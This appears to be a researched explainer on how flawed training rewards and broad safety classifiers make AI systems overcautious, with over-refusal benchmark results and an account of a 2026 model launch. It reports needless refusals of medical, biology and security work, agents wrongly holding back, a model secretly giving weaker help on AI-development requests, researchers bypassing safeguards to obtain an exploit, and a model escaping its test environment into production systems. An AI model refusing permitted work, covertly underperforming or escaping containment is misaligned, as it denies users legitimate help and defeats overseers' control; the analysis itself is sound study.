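# Wrongly Penalized Good Behavior and Overcautious AI Systems

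## What does it mean for training to punish good behavior?

A language model such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude gets much of its behavior from a stage of training in which software scores its responses. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring responses less likely. Sometimes the software gives a low score to a response that the developers wanted, and training then discourages good behavior just as it would bad behavior. After many such errors, the model may refuse harmless requests, add too many caveats, or lose a useful habit.

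*Overcaution* means needless refusals and hedging, and avoidance of topics or actions that the developers permit. Much of the research concerns *over-refusal*, which is declining a request that the system's own rules allow. *Say No Too Often*, a survey by Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), describes over-refusal as the rejection of benign queries "due to overly conservative alignment", where alignment is the training that fits a model's conduct to its developers' intentions. The first definition is safer because the survey's includes a cause, and the cause is in dispute. Wrong scores during training are one possible cause, but a model might also become overcautious when every score is right, and a developer may choose a cautious model.

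### From predicting text to earning a score

Developers first train a model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large body of text. This step, called pretraining, produces a model that writes fluently but doesn't reliably follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI observed that predicting the next token on a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They added three more steps after pretraining. Two years later, Mu, Helyar and colleagues called much the same sequence a standard pipeline in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024).

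Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good responses. The team then trained GPT-3, OpenAI's pretrained model, to imitate examples covering about 13,000 prompts, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. Next, the contractors ranked several responses to the same prompt from best to worst. The team used rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict which response people would prefer. The last step was reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The language model wrote responses, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model so that it would score higher. People preferred the responses of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

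A mistake has different effects at different stages of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples, so an example that refuses a harmless question directly teaches it to refuse, but training doesn't penalize anything the model itself wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the responses and the scorer gives only numbers. Researchers call the model in this role the *policy*, meaning a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The score usually covers the whole response and comes without a reason. If a correct answer gets a zero, only the scores of other attempts can show whether the arithmetic or the formatting was at fault.

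Repeated adjustment can make the policy very different from the fluent model it started as. To limit this, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) subtracts a penalty from the reward, with expected size β × KL(π, ρ). Here π is the policy, ρ is the starting model, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much their probabilities differ. It is zero when they agree everywhere. The constant β controls the strength of the penalty.

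This KL penalty reduces the effect of a wrong score because it penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model's behavior. But it also reduces the effect of right scores, and it can be weak. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model, sets β at 0.001. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 training steps. If a habit has faded by step 400, it is just as faint in the new reference model, so the KL penalty no longer helps restore it.

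### What does the scoring

*DeepSeek-R1* gives an example of training with several scorers. For mathematics and programming, DeepSeek used a *verifier*, a program or model that marks a response right or wrong against a reference answer or a test. The mathematics checker compares the final answer with the known one, and the code checker runs the program on a set of test cases. Writing and general questions have no reference answers, so DeepSeek trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses. For safety, it trained another on 106,000 prompts, each with a response labeled "safe" or "unsafe".

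That safety scorer is close to a *harm classifier*, a model that estimates whether a text is harmful. Using a harm classifier as the source of rewards can encourage needless refusals, because a refusal normally contains nothing harmful and so gets a perfect score even if the request should have been answered. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) addresses this by using a moderation classifier's harm score as the reward only on harmful prompts. For harmless and ambiguous prompts, it uses a general reward model that measures whether the response did the task.

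Developers can also add scorers together. Mu and colleagues compute

R_total = R_rm + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

where R_rm is the reward model's score. Most of the φ terms are the probabilities, according to a grading model, that some simple statement about the response is true, for instance that it contains judgmental language. The w terms are weights, which the team fitted on synthetic responses in a known order of merit. With a sum like this, one bad weight or one misreading by the grader can drag down a response that the reward model rated highly.

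### One mistake with two names

Whether a score is wrong depends on what the designer wanted, which is sometimes a refusal. The rules that Mu and colleagues worked from assign each type of request one of three ideal responses: compliance, a brief refusal, or a gentler refusal that acknowledges the user's distress. A refusal that follows these rules is good behavior, so penalizing it is as much an error as penalizing a helpful answer.

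Crossing the quality of the response with the score gives four cases.

| | High score | Low score, or a harm flag |
|---|---|---|
| Good response (the designer wanted it) | Correct reward | Wrong penalty. Verifier researchers: "false negative". Harm-classifier researchers: "false positive". |
| Bad response (the designer did not want it) | Wrong reward. Verifier researchers: "false positive". Harm-classifier researchers: "false negative". | Correct penalty |

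The terms conflict because the two groups test for opposite things. A verifier tests for correctness, so "positive" means correct, and *TinyV* (2025), a study of answer checkers in mathematics, uses "false negative" for right answers that a checker marks wrong. A harm classifier tests for harm, so "positive" means harmful. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) uses "false positives" for cases "where classifiers fire on out-of-scope content", meaning that they flag harmless text.

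Research on verifiers and research on harm classifiers both use the term *false positive* correctly, but the two meanings are easy to confuse. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) reports that some false positives can wreck a training run. The paper studies verifiers, so it means bad answers that earn a reward, but a reader used to harm classifiers could easily think it means harmless answers that earn a flag. The term *wrong penalty* avoids this confusion. It means a low reward, or a harm flag, for a response that the designer wanted. *Wrong reward* means the opposite error.

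Benchmark builders use "false positive" to mean an error by the finished system. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), for example, puts questions about protein design to 19 models and counts each refusal of a benign question as a false positive. Such a refusal can occur even if no scorer made a mistake during training, so a high false-positive rate on this kind of benchmark is evidence of over-refusal but not, by itself, of wrong penalties.

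### How a score becomes a push

Many current training methods do not use the raw score. They compare each response with others that the policy wrote for the same prompt. In the version that *DeepSeek-R1* uses, called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the policy writes 16 responses to a question, and each gets an *advantage*:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if its advantage is negative. The method also caps how much any one update can gain by changing a response's probability.

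Suppose a user asks how to kill a Python process, which in programming means stopping a running program. This is a *borderline harmless prompt*, a harmless request that resembles a harmful one. The policy writes four responses, three that give the command and one that refuses. A faulty scorer reacts to the word "kill" in the three answers and gives each a 0, while the refusal gets a 1.

- Rewards: 0, 0, 0, 1
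- Group mean 0.25, standard deviation 0.43
- Advantages: −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73

Training now makes the refusal more likely and the answers less likely. With the correct scores (1, 1, 1, 0), each advantage would have had the same size but the opposite sign.

No response in this example got a negative reward. Training discourages a response whenever it scores below its group's average, even slightly. If four responses get rewards of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, the last has an advantage of −1.73, the same as if the rewards were 1, 1, 1 and 0, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in the size of the gap. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, that one variant of the method, Dr. GRPO, omits this division. Under Dr. GRPO, the response that scored 0.6 would get −0.225, and the one that scored zero would get −0.75.

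If all four responses had given the command and the scorer had flagged them all, every reward would equal the mean and every advantage would be zero. Gupta and Joshi point out that such groups produce no gradient, so they don't push the model in any direction. A wrong penalty therefore does damage only when another response to the same prompt escapes it. If the scorer is oversensitive to harm, the response most likely to escape is a refusal.

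### Random and systematic errors

A policy can learn very different things from two scorers that make equally many mistakes. Egashira and colleagues call an error *random* if its probability depends only on whether the response is truly right or wrong, and *systematic* if it also depends on the prompt or on anything else about the response.

Random errors mostly leave the direction of learning alone. Gupta and Joshi write r* for the reward the designer intends, ρ⁻ for the rate of wrong penalties and ρ⁺ for the rate of wrong rewards. The average reward that the scorer gives out is then

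ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) × r*

If a verifier randomly rejects a fifth of correct answers and never accepts an incorrect one, correct answers earn an average reward of 0.8 and incorrect ones earn 0. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.8, but correct answers still earn more, and changing their style would not make them more likely to be accepted. Incorrect answers would earn more on average only if the rate of rejecting correct answers and the rate of accepting incorrect ones added up to more than 1.

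A policy controls its responses but not its prompts, so a systematic error that depends on some feature of the response creates an incentive to drop that feature. In one of their experiments on arithmetic problems, Egashira and colleagues rigged the verifier to reject any correct answer that contained a certain mathematical formatting mark. In another, it rejected correct answers in English. Correct answers without the mark, or in another language, still earned full reward, so the policy could avoid the penalty without getting the arithmetic wrong.

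Egashira and colleagues note that error rates stay constant under random noise but can change under systematic error as the policy learns what to avoid. For example, if a verifier wrongly rejects English and the policy stops writing English, the number of wrong penalties falls toward zero even though the verifier has not improved.

### A refusal may come from outside the model

The refusals discussed so far come from the policy itself, but many services also use a separate harm classifier to filter the model's inputs or outputs. For example, Anthropic describes smaller models that monitor Claude Fable 5 for risky biology requests and outputs. When one of them flags something, the service sends the request to Opus 5, a different model that is less capable in biology. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page for the Opus 5 and 5.5 models, the checks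 on those models cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger them.

A learned refusal is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so every copy of those weights includes it. When a filter wrongly blocks a request, one user loses one answer, but the weights don't change and the developer can fix the filter without altering the model. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology reroutings by about 85% by rewriting the rules for the classifier and retraining the classifier on new data. Some of the remaining blocks are deliberate, because the company blocks some requests that are very probably benign as a safety margin, though it still calls these blocks false positives.

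A benchmark that only counts refusals can mix refusals the model learned with blocks by a separate filter. Weidener and colleagues attribute the refusals they got from Anthropic's models largely to the service around the models. One of their reasons is that 99.8% of those refusals were judged to have the same cause, safety policy. This is weak evidence, since a learned refusal could easily get the same label. Their test of different system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) provides somewhat better evidence. Rewording the prompts changed the refusal rates of two Anthropic models by at most 6.7 percentage points, compared with 26.7 to 86.7 points for three models from other companies. A separate filter might well ignore such rewording, but a model can also learn to refuse consistently, so the test doesn't settle whether the refusals were learned.

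Test conditions also affect what a model's score measures. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. It tests proprietary models through their makers' own services and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. A proprietary model's score can therefore reflect a filter as well as the model, while an open-weight model's score reflects only the model.

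The same software is sometimes used both to filter a model's responses and to train the model. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) presents a family of harm classifiers for both jobs. One variant checks a response as it is generated and can trigger a stop midway, without retraining the model. Another can supply the reward in reinforcement learning, and *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) uses Qwen3Guard this way. On sensitive prompts, its classifications determine whether a response earns up to 0.5 for safety, and whether it earns 1.0 for complying or 0 for over-refusing. If Qwen3Guard misclassifies a harmless answer while filtering, one user loses that answer, but the same error during training produces a low reward that can make the model less likely to give such answers to anyone.

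## How overcautious are current AI systems, and how much of it is a mistake?

How overcautious current AI systems are depends heavily on the model and the subject. In tests published in the summer of 2026, Claude Fable 5 refused 99.4% of a set of rare-disease cases and 0.5% of a set of mental health conversations. Most other models in those two tests refused nothing. Many refusals of harmless requests come from filters that a developer deliberately made too broad, so not every needless refusal is a mistake.

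### How researchers count needless refusals

Almost every model answers a plainly innocent question, so a test of over-refusal needs harmless prompts that a model might refuse. XSTest, the first benchmark (standard test) built for this purpose, has 250 of them in ten categories, all written by hand. Weidener and colleagues credit it with showing that models refuse clearly safe requests when the wording resembles something unsafe. The benchmark also includes unsafe lookalikes, which bring the total to 450 prompts, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page. Without them, a model could get a perfect score by answering everything.

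The lab's page has results for 81 models and marks the benchmark as saturated, usually meaning the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. Writing hard prompts by hand is slow, so Cui, Chiang and colleagues automated the work in *OR-Bench* (2025). They generated 80,000 harmless prompts that seem likely to trigger a refusal, picked out about 1,000 that were difficult for even the strongest models, and added 600 toxic prompts to catch models that answer indiscriminately. They tested 32 models from eight families. According to Weidener and colleagues, the models with stronger safety training tended to over-refuse more.

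Measuring refusals also requires a rule for what counts as one. For Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* data, a program marks each response as a refusal or not by searching for typical refusal phrases. This takes little compute and is fairly accurate. When Weidener and colleagues compared a similar program with a panel of three AI judges on 150 of their own prompts, the two agreed 97.3% of the time, and all four disagreements were hedged refusals that the program had missed. But a yes-or-no score misses another form of overcaution, in which a response answers half the question and buries the rest in warnings.

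The newest general measure is the Safety Index, which Artificial Analysis launched on December 1, 2026. It combines five evaluations, including a version of OR-Bench and a set of harmful requests disguised with common adversarial techniques. The score is a weighted mean of how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless requests about the same type of harm, with more weight on the refusals. In the launch article, Artificial Analysis also treats refusals by the API (the interface through which programs call a model) separately from refusals by the model itself.

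The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. Artificial Analysis left out subjects where the right response is a matter of judgment, such as bias and manipulation, and plans to add them later. That makes the scoring less controversial, but a good score is weak evidence of how a model handles fields such as biology and computer security, where an expert and an attacker may type the same sentence.

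### Biology, and why a raw refusal rate misleads

RefusalBench, the protein-design benchmark by Weidener and colleagues, covers one of those fields. It has 141 prompts in 47 groups of three, and each group sets the same task for three different proteins. In one group, the task is to design a molecule that binds tightly to the target. The benign version names a human protein that drug developers study, the borderline version names a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and the "dual-use" version names a bacterial toxin on a US government list of dangerous agents. Because the task stays the same, a difference in refusals within a group should come from the protein.

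In May 2026 the team sent each prompt five times to each of 19 models. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Together, the models refused the benign prompts 20% of the time. Selected results follow, with *J* explained below.

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | All prompts | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 90.9% | 0.23 |
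| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 91.9% | 100% | 75.0% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.00 |

The "all prompts" column is a poor measure of safety, because it doesn't show whether a model distinguishes harmless requests from dangerous ones. Kimi K2.6 and Llama 3.3 don't distinguish much between them. Kimi has the highest refusal rate in that column, but it refuses requests about human proteins almost as often as requests about toxins, so a refusal from Kimi is very weak evidence that a request is dangerous. Llama is the least overcautious model, but it also refused just one of 75 attempts at prompts that any well-trained model should refuse.

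Weidener and colleagues measure that ability with Youden's J, a statistic borrowed from medical testing:

J = (refusal rate on dual-use prompts) − (refusal rate on benign prompts)

A model's J is 1 if it refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign ones, and 0 if it refuses both equally often. Grok 4.20 has the highest J, 0.79, although it ranks only seventh by overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 performed almost identically, but version 4.7 refused 23 more of the prompts, 21 of them benign. The earlier versions already refused every dual-use prompt, so 4.7 could not improve there, and J fell from 0.67 to 0.23. Weidener and colleagues have since updated their online table, which shows the next version, Opus 4.8, refusing 57% of benign prompts. That is lower than 4.7's rate but still well above 4.5's, though a partly different panel of judges scored it.

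J counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct, even though these prompts describe a legitimate research purpose. The team therefore also computed J with 15 prompts that ask for something harmful and mention no defensive or medical purpose. On that version, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rises from 0.13 to 0.92, because it refuses nearly all of those 15 prompts while helping, usually with caveats, on most of the others. Whether Gemini is well calibrated or too permissive depends on whether a scientist should get help with a listed toxin, which the benchmark can't settle.

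On the 15 blatantly harmful prompts, every refusal from an Anthropic model was a content-filter block, further evidence that a separate filter produces many of Anthropic's refusals.

### Medicine, mental health and agents

Outside protein design, most recent models refuse very little. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) tested 20 models on 610 conversations about mental health, where one might expect a lot of caution. Claude Opus 5 refused 1.6% of them, Claude Fable 5 refused 0.5%, and the other 18 models refused none. The few refusals were odd. Several of Opus 5's were replies to clinicians asking about patient care, and all three of Fable 5's concerned neurodegeneration, such as the prevalence of Alzheimer's disease.

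Agents, models that carry out tasks by taking actions, seem to be more cautious. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) presents 106 workplace scenarios in which an agent must either go ahead with an action or hold back. Going ahead is right in 56 of them, and holding back is right in the other 50. Across 30 combinations of model and settings, agents wrongly held back in 28.1% of the first group and wrongly went ahead in 1.0% of the second. The paper argues that the imbalance is real because the two groups are almost equal in size, but they may not be equally difficult. The designers built 51 scenarios to tempt agents into needless caution and only 25 to tempt them into recklessness, so 28.1% is probably higher than the rate in ordinary work.

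Some Claude models also refuse many items on tests that have no obvious connection to danger. *GlobeBench* (2026), which measures how well models can simulate environments in text, recorded 3,696 refusals by providers, all from four of the 20 models. The refusal rate was 80% for Fable 5 and 64% for Opus 5, and it fell to 41% for each of the newer releases, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

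The best-documented case of deliberate overcaution is the launch of Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Anthropic released the same model under two names. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 went to everyone, with classifiers that screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor. When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user got a notice.

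Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal" and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. It deliberately routed most biology and chemistry requests to the older model. The overall average doesn't show how often the safeguards affected people in those fields. If biology made up 3% of sessions, for example, a filter could block every biology session and still trigger in less than 5% of all sessions.

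Complaints came quickly. Fortune (2026) quoted Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, calling the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". A less visible restriction caused more anger. Anthropic had disclosed in the model's system card, a long technical document, that the model would give less effective help with requests related to developing frontier language models, without notifying the user. The programmer Simon Willison described a "huge outcry". Anthropic apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised that these requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8 like the others. Willison welcomed the visibility but wanted the company to drop the restriction altogether.

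On June 12 the US government applied export controls to both models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic suspended the models for everyone because it couldn't check nationality in real time. Anthropic's tests then showed that every other model it tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. It trained a new classifier anyway, which blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. Access returned on July 1. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

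The most detailed outside measurement comes from that period. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) tested Fable 5, two older Claude models and GPT-5 on eight sets of medical questions. Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the questions in MedQA, which are modeled on US medical licensing exams, and 20.0% of those in PubMedQA, which are about the findings of published abstracts. The other three models refused at most 0.4% of any set of text questions. On RareBench, which asks for possible diagnoses based on a list of symptoms, Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases.

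Difficulty doesn't explain the refusals. Fable 5 failed to get 258 MedQA questions right, mostly because it refused them, and the other three models all answered 215 of those correctly. Fable 5 scored 96.6% on the questions it did answer. The prompt's wording wasn't the main problem on RareBench either, since Fable 5 still refused 90.7% of the refused cases when Okonkwo and colleagues resubmitted them without the clinical framing. On MedQA, 92.3% of the refused questions came from the preclinical part of the exam, which covers basic science, compared with 45.1% of the questions the model answered. Questions about receptors or antibodies might plausibly trigger a filter meant to detect research biology.

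Okonkwo and colleagues also looked for the promised switch to Opus 4.8 and didn't find it. The API listed Fable 5 as the responding model in all 1,945 refusals. Most of the refusals they examined contained no text, though some included substantial clinical reasoning that a block had cut off. So people using Anthropic's apps got an answer from a somewhat weaker model, while these researchers, who called the API directly, got no replacement answer.

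After the August update to the biology classifier, Fable 5 answered far more questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology. It still hands over requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic conceded that this leaves it unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

### What refusals cost a defender

Security professionals have a similar complaint. In *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco's threat research group, Talos, Bianco (2026) uses the title phrase to mean the time defenders lose when a model refuses to take apart malware or explain a working exploit. An analyst who gets a refusal has to do the work by hand, possibly during an attack.

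Bianco's main example is from July 2026. An unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face's staff asked their usual cloud model to help with the forensic investigation, it refused. They switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run themselves, and lost time doing so. Bianco argues that most organizations could not have switched so easily. Attackers, meanwhile, can pick a model that doesn't refuse or strip the safety training out of one that does.

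Cisco sells security products, and Bianco gives neither a refusal rate for defensive work nor an estimate of how long the delay lasted. One incident can't establish how common the problem is, but it does show that a refusal can do much more harm than irritating a user, and that the people harmed are sometimes those the safeguards exist to protect.

### When refusing a harmless request is the right choice

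Whether a filter is too strict depends on how bad its two kinds of error are. Suppose a request has probability *p* of being harmful, given everything the system can observe. Let *r* be the loss from refusing a harmless request and *h* the loss from answering a harmful one. Correct decisions have zero loss.

- Expected cost of answering: p × h
- Expected cost of refusing: (1 − p) × r

Refusing is better when p × h is greater than (1 − p) × r. Moving the terms with p to one side gives p × (r + h) > r, so the system should refuse when

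p > r / (r + h)

If answering a harmful request is 99 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, a system should refuse any request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. Given 1,000 requests that each have a 2% chance, a system using this cutoff would refuse them all. About 980 would be harmless, so a benchmark would record a very high false-positive rate. But if refusing a harmless request counts as one unit of harm, refusing them all does about 980 units of harm, while answering them all would do about 20 × 99 = 1,980. A developer who accepts these numbers should therefore choose to refuse all 1,000, knowing that most are harmless.

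The safety margin in Anthropic's filters follows the same logic, and the company made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Anthropic also gives a reason that the formula leaves out, which is that many jailbreaks (tricks for getting around safeguards) unlock only a little more than the filter allows. With a wide margin, such a jailbreak gets an attacker only harmless material from inside the margin.

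The cutoff in the formula depends only on the ratio of the two harms. If r is really ten times what the developer assumed, the cutoff rises from 1% to about 9%, and the system should answer all 1,000 requests. Bianco's complaint on behalf of incident responders is essentially that r has been set too low. His remark about attackers using other models supports the same conclusion for a different reason. If nine out of ten refused attackers get the same help elsewhere, a refusal prevents only a tenth of the harm, and the cutoff again rises to about 9%.

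The second argument is strongest where the help is easy to find. In Anthropic's tests after the Amazon report, for example, every model it tried could produce the exploit. Blocking that behavior can't have prevented much harm, yet it made the filter worse for ordinary programmers. It more likely helped by getting the export controls lifted or by keeping the margin intact against other tricks. The argument is weaker for abilities that only a few models have. Anthropic found in its assessments that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon help unavailable anywhere else. For that kind of request, h may be so large that almost any plausible r leads to a very low cutoff.

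Sending a blocked request to another model also lowers r. If an answer from Opus 4.8 is three-quarters as good as one from Fable 5, a wrongly blocked user loses only a quarter as much as they would from an outright refusal, and the 1% cutoff falls to about 0.25%. A stricter filter is then reasonable for users whose requests are rerouted, but not for API users who get an empty response, and the same classifier served both groups.

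The comparison behind r also matters. Anthropic says the alternative to a very broad biology filter was to hold Fable 5 back for weeks or months. Compared with that delay, biologists lost little in June, since they could keep using the older model, and everyone else gained a better one. This is a good defense of launching with the filter, but it weakens every month the filter stays broad, because the realistic alternative becomes a better classifier rather than a delayed release.

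Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, sets out how Claude should behave. It says that failing to help has a downside in most cases, even if that downside is sometimes worth accepting, and that the risks of overcaution are as real as those of doing harm. But the constitution guides the model, and a separate classifier can block a request that the model, following the constitution, would have answered.

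How to read the benchmark scores also depends on how bad each kind of error is. J gives equal weight to a percentage point of needless refusals and a percentage point of missed harm. That is right only if the rarity of harmful requests exactly offsets their severity, for instance if 1 request in 100 is harmful and missing it is 99 times as bad as a needless refusal. If missing it were 999 times as bad instead, and every dual-use prompt counted as harmful, the refusal rates in the table would give Grok 4.20 an average loss per request of about 1.86 and Claude Opus 4.5 about 0.33, where 1 is the loss from a needless refusal. Opus 4.5 would therefore do better even though Grok has the better J. Opus 4.7, which Weidener and colleagues describe as a regression, would also do better than Grok. It would still do worse than Opus 4.5, because it refuses more benign prompts and catches no more of the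 others.

### Refusals that no cutoff can justify

A deliberate policy can explain refusals only if they depend on the estimated danger. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), which offered models choices between a sure option and a gamble, found a case where they clearly don't. In a task about autonomy, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first. Changing the order can't make the question more dangerous, so the system must have been wrong in one of the two orders, whatever cutoff Anthropic had in mind. Opus 5.5 also refused every time in some versions where the choice concerned the model itself and nothing of value was at stake. Two earlier models, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, never refused in the study. The refusals came from a safety filter that returned no explanation, so their cause remains unknown.

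It is harder to tell whether the rise in refusals from Opus 4.5 to 4.7 was a mistake. Opus 4.7 refused 21 more benign prompts but was no more cautious on the dual-use prompts, which looks like a plain error. Weidener and colleagues found no sign in their data that the extra refusals had a benefit, but RefusalBench could have missed one because it has just 47 dual-use prompts and doesn't test jailbreaks. Anthropic would be better placed to say whether there was any benefit.

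Fable 5's biology reroutings fell by 85% in August, which gives a rough estimate of how many had been avoidable. Anthropic's checks found that the new classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research content, so most of the requests blocked in June were ones the company was willing to answer once its classifier could recognize them. Anthropic had chosen to block them at launch, using a crude classifier. The crude classifier explains at most 85% of the reroutings, because Anthropic also rewrote its rules for what to block, and some requests may have become acceptable without any improvement in the classifier's judgment.

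## Where do wrong penalties come from?

Training scores can come from people, reward models that imitate people, verifiers or harm classifiers, and all of these sometimes mark down the response that the developer wanted. Measured rates of this mistake range from about 5% of good responses to more than half, depending on the scorer and the test. Mistakes in training scores change the model itself, whereas the classifier that blocked so many harmless biology questions at Fable 5's launch was a filter and left the model unchanged.

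### People who rank the responses

Raters need detailed safety instructions because the right response may be an answer, a refusal or something in between. Mu and colleagues warn that if the instructions leave a gap, raters may fall back on their personal biases, and the trained model may turn out overcautious or judgmental. When raters ranked responses to requests about self-harm in one of the team's experiments at OpenAI, some favored responses with a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries. A response with advice that works anywhere could therefore be ranked below one with the US number.

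Experienced raters don't prevent the problem. Mu and colleagues wanted a model trained on human safety ratings to compare with their own method, which scores responses by explicit rules. Their annotators had been labeling similar prompts for several months. For each prompt, the annotator collected four responses and rated them from 1 to 7. If the prompt called for a refusal, a short, polite one got a 7, a rambling one got less, and a response with forbidden content got a 1. The team trained a reward model on these ratings and used it to train a policy. The policy got a perfect score for safety, but it refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation set.

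The researchers traced the failure to their own instructions. They had asked for a diverse set of responses but hadn't said how many of the harmless prompts should come with a refusal as an example of what not to do. Only a third did. Refusals therefore appeared as good examples three times as often as they appeared as bad ones, and the reward model gave refusals of harmless prompts almost the same score as helpful answers. The safety ratings were enough to cause this even though they made up just 1% of the reward model's training data.

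A little arithmetic shows how the imbalance works. A reward model gives each response a number r, and under the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that response 1 beats response 2 is

exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Suppose refusals win three-quarters of their comparisons, and the reward model hasn't learned to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. It then fits the data best by scoring every refusal about 1.1 points above its competitor, because that gap gives predicted odds of exp(1.1), or about 3 to 1, which is a 75% chance of winning. It would score refusals higher on harmless prompts too. A real reward model uses the prompt, so the effect is weaker, but it can learn that some refusals are bad only if the data contain bad refusals.

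Every rating in such a dataset can be correct, because the wrong penalties appear later, when the reward model infers what the ratings left out. They are therefore hard to catch by auditing the raters, and Mu and colleagues point out that a team may not notice such a problem until reinforcement learning is over.

To repair the data, the team replaced one flawed response to each harmless prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50, then trained a new model, which became the paper's human-feedback baseline. Researchers on the team judged its responses without knowing which model had written them. It answered 84.7% of the harmless prompts, compared with 98.1% for a model trained on helpfulness alone. None of its responses contained disallowed content, while 6.4% of the helpfulness-only model's did. So even after the correction, safety ratings from trained people raised needless refusals from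 about 2% to about 15%.

That 15% doesn't measure how often good behavior was wrongly penalized. It may come partly from raters, partly from the remaining imbalance, and partly from a policy that learned to refuse in general, and the paper doesn't separate these causes. The baseline also comes from a team promoting a competing method, although the team fixed the baseline's worst flaw. On the XSTest prompts alone, the same model refused 4.5%, so the refusal rate depends a lot on the prompts.

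In the same project, human labelers and an automatic labeler also disagreed about the right type of response to some prompts. The humans agreed with 85% of the automatic labeler's "comply" decisions and 90% of its firm refusal decisions. Where they disagreed, at least one label was wrong, and training on a wrong label would penalize the response the designers wanted.

### Reward models that prefer a refusal

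Developers used to check a reward model mainly by measuring how often it agreed with the human choices in test sets from earlier projects. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, the first benchmark designed for reward models. Each item is a prompt with two responses, one of which a person has verified as better. The reward model scores the two separately and passes if the better response gets the higher score. Random scores would pass 50% of the time.

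The part that bears on over-refusal uses 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words, adapted from XSTest. For these prompts, a scorer should rate the helpful answer above the refusal. A companion set has 154 prompts that do warrant a refusal. The results for five of the scorers differ widely.

| Scorer | Prefers the refusal when it should | Prefers the answer when it should |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 100.0% | 87.2% |
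| Starling-RM-34B | 97.4% | 93.6% |
| StableLM 2 12B Chat | 91.6% | 56.8% |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 80.5% | 41.6% |
| UltraRM-13B | 66.2% | 94.8% |

Qwen1.5-14B-Chat ranked the refusal higher in 146 of the 250 harmless cases, which is worse than chance. But this result is extreme: it is the lowest among the eight scorers that Lambert and colleagues chose to illustrate the safety results, and six of those eight scored between 87% and 95%.

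Qwen1.5-14B-Chat is also a chat model rather than a purpose-built reward model. Its makers used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains a chat model on ranked pairs without any separate reward model. Researchers can still calculate an implied score for a response y to a prompt x:

β × log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

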